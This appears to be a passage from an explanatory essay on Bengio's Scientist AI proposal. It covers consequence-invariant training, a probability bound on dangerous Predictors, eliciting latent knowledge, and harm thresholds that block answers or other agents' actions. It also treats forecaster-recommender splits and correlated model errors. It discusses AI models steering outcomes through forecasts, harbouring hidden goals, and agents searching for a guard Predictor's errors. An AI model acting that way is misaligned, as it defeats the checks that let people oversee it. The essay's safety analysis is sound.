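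Computing that number exactly is infeasible, so the Predictor approximates it. It can answer immediately, or it can average over statements from the Explainer. For the valley, it might average the risk if the snow upstream has melted (12%) and the risk if it hasn't (4%), and report 8%. The reader can see which statements the number is based on.

Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in a technical sense, meaning that no preference about what happens affects its output. It can still be wrong if it has too little data, a bad prior or too little computing power.

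#### No reward for consequences

The remedy for steering is *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed predictions. The Predictor can still forecast the future, including the effects of its own forecasts. But training would not reward it for frightening a town into evacuating just because the result is easy to predict.

The rule covers selection as well as rewards. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the model based on how accurate each version was in use. The valley's developer picked the frightening version that way. Developers may include what happened in a larger dataset for a later model, but only as more events to explain.

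This rule is hard for a company to follow. A vendor that drops a version because customers disliked its forecasts, or keeps one because it sold well, has selected for the consequences of the forecasts, even without changing the training code. A nonprofit may find the rule easier to follow, but any business that sells forecasts will be tempted to break it in this way.

#### The bound on dangerous predictors

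Even a sound objective might yield a dangerous model by chance, because many different Predictors can fit the data about equally well. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely that is at any point in training:

$$\text{chance of a dangerous Predictor} \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it, with its safety checks in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. If all possible Predictors were sorted, before any training, into bands by how well they would score in training, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

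The case for a small *R* is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger in 40 separate checks, and a random Predictor of that quality has a 50% chance of doing so in each one. If the errors are independent, about one Predictor in a trillion will underestimate it in all 40.

But the 40 checks might not be independent. A general tendency to play down harm could cause a model to fail all of them at once, and such tendencies may not be rare. This problem matters even more for ordinary motivated forecasts. Raising one river's flood probability from 8% to 12% takes no coordination, and a single mild preference for evacuating is enough to do the same for a thousand rivers. The bound is meant for catastrophes, and it gives a town little assurance that its forecast isn't off by four percentage points.

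The case for a small *C* is that training has no signal pointing toward harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only through an accidental link with something training does favour. The hitchhiking simulation is a reason for caution, because an accidental link was enough to spread the trait. If a habit's log-odds rise by 0.01 per batch, its odds grow about 22,000-fold over 1,000 batches. Those examples come from reinforcement learning, which the Predictor's training avoids, and the bound compares only Predictors that fit the data equally well. Still, the size of *C* in practice has to be measured rather than deduced.

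### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not reward the Predictor for making the world more predictable, which is many people's first worry about a system built for accuracy. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so changing the world would not improve its score. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan spread over many answers harder to carry out. This argument seems right about what training rewards, but it is less conclusive about preferences a model might develop without being rewarded for them, which the bound is meant to address.

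A harder problem is that a model's output might not include all of its internal beliefs. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report them *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer helps because the Predictor has to assign probabilities to the statements in its explanation, and training penalises explanations that don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that this wouldn't catch beliefs the model can't express in language. They argue that the bound would still apply, because a hidden goal would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to do serious harm.

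The data will contain plenty of gauge readings but few established facts about what a foreign government intends, because nearly all the evidence on that subject is what people say. If asked about those intentions in the wording reserved for facts, the Predictor might go back to repeating people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect that the true state of affairs will be the simplest explanation of many people's statements, and that the distinction between claims and facts will carry over to new subjects. They describe both as premises to test, and the Predictor's usefulness for intelligence work depends heavily on them.

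They are also open about what they leave out:

- deliberate misuse by people
- honest mistakes from too little data or computing power
- agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors interacting
- a prior or dataset that somebody rigged to produce a convenient answer

Safety in their sense is also relative to the posterior, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. They say what the labelling step must achieve but don't supply a finished method for it. Labelling most of what people have ever written is a large job, and a labeller that treats the claims in a ministry's press release as facts would let the ministry's preferences into the forecasts.

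The Predictor also has to be trained from scratch rather than built from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing model on labelled data as a cheaper experiment. This could show whether the approach reduces bias, but not whether it removes bias entirely.

### A forecast that pulls the trigger

Scientist AI makes some decisions automatically. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of certain harms compared with giving no answer. If the increase in log-odds is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer. LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to block harmful actions by other companies' AI agents.

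The Predictor makes a forecast, and a rule turns it into an action without a person reviewing it, as when a bank refuses everyone below a certain credit score. People supply the values by choosing which harms count and where to set the threshold. The threshold's units also matter, because a threshold of 0.5 in log-odds blocks both an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% and one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million. A town that cares about expected losses would treat those two cases very differently.

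This arrangement fits the forecast-only position if the people who set the threshold do so openly and can change it. It also makes the Predictor's errors more consequential, because a small underestimate can let a harmful action through, and it gives everyone whose actions are checked a reason to look for such underestimates.

Bengio hopes to build agents from the same parts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests using the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing accordingly. Karnofsky's longer program worked much the same way. Bengio acknowledges that a clever system for choosing actions could search for cases where the Predictor is wrong, and he wants the Predictor to give a confidence level with each answer so that the system can reject the doubtful ones.

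### One model to forecast and another to recommend

A town can separate the two jobs without waiting for Scientist AI. It can have one model make a forecast and log it, then give the log and the town's costs to a second model that recommends an action. Rewarding the second model for good advice then doesn't change the forecaster's weights. If the forecaster has no information about which plan the second model favors, it can't adjust its probability to support that plan.

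The recommender can still distort the forecasts it relies on by choosing among them. Suppose it gets forecasts for all 12,288 plans for the valley, each of which leaves a true risk of 8%. The forecaster's errors are unbiased, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest forecast will be about 4%, purely by chance. If the recommender picks that plan, the mayor gets a forecast that understates its risk, even though neither model has a preference.

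The town can correct this by asking a fresh copy of the forecaster about the chosen plan alone and reporting the second answer. That works if the errors vary randomly between runs. If the forecaster always underrates the danger of a certain kind of plan, every copy will do so, and the recommender will keep finding plans of that kind. A forecaster from another company would be a better check if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

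#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spiro's results suggest that different models often make similar errors. For each of the 568 questions, Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each model's probability. The resulting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models probably knew made no real difference. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

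However, that figure overstates how much the models share. Some of the correlation arises because all three are forecasting the same outcome, which nobody can fully predict. Suppose two forecasters know that each of many events has a 50% chance of happening, but each adds independent errors of about ten percentage points to their forecasts. Their errors, measured in Spiro's way, would have a correlation of about 0.96, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

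The direction of the errors is better evidence. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14, and luck in the outcomes can't easily explain that over so many questions. A town that compared two of these models would have seen them agree on a risk that was too high. Current models forecast far better than these three, so the size of the shared bias has probably changed, but there is no reason to assume it has gone.

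The models may have got their errors from people. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, the models' errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the Metaculus crowd. Five areas is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions. But if models inherit mistakes from the text people write, switching suppliers won't help much, because every supplier trains on much the same text. Labelling claims as claims is an attempt to keep models from inheriting those mistakes.

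Spiro studied accuracy, not preferences, so we don't yet know whether models from different companies lean toward the same actions. If they all lean toward evacuation, a second forecaster will support the first one's biased forecasts, and zero-sum scoring between them won't expose the bias. To find it, the town would have to compare both sets of forecasts with what the rivers did.

### Testing the forecast and the advice separately

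A biased forecast is very hard to find by judging the whole system on its results, such as whether towns that use it lose less money than towns that don't.

Suppose rivers have flood risks spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and a model adds four percentage points to every forecast. Under the 10% rule, this changes the decision only where the true risk is between 6% and 10%, which is one river in ten. Each of those needless evacuations costs the town 200,000 on average, or 20,000 per river across all rivers. Flood losses vary so much that a trial would need about 34,000 rivers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the forecasts with how often the rivers flooded would reveal the bias using about 720 rivers.

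Researchers also need to test whether the advice helps, because a perfectly calibrated model may never mention sandbags, or may give advice that mayors ignore. That requires a randomised trial like the one suggested for judges, in which some towns get forecasts and advice, some get only forecasts and some get neither.

When one model both forecasts and recommends, its developer should repeat both tests after every update, because training meant to improve the advice may have changed the probabilities. With separate models, a new recommender doesn't affect the forecaster's record, so the town needs to retest only the advice.
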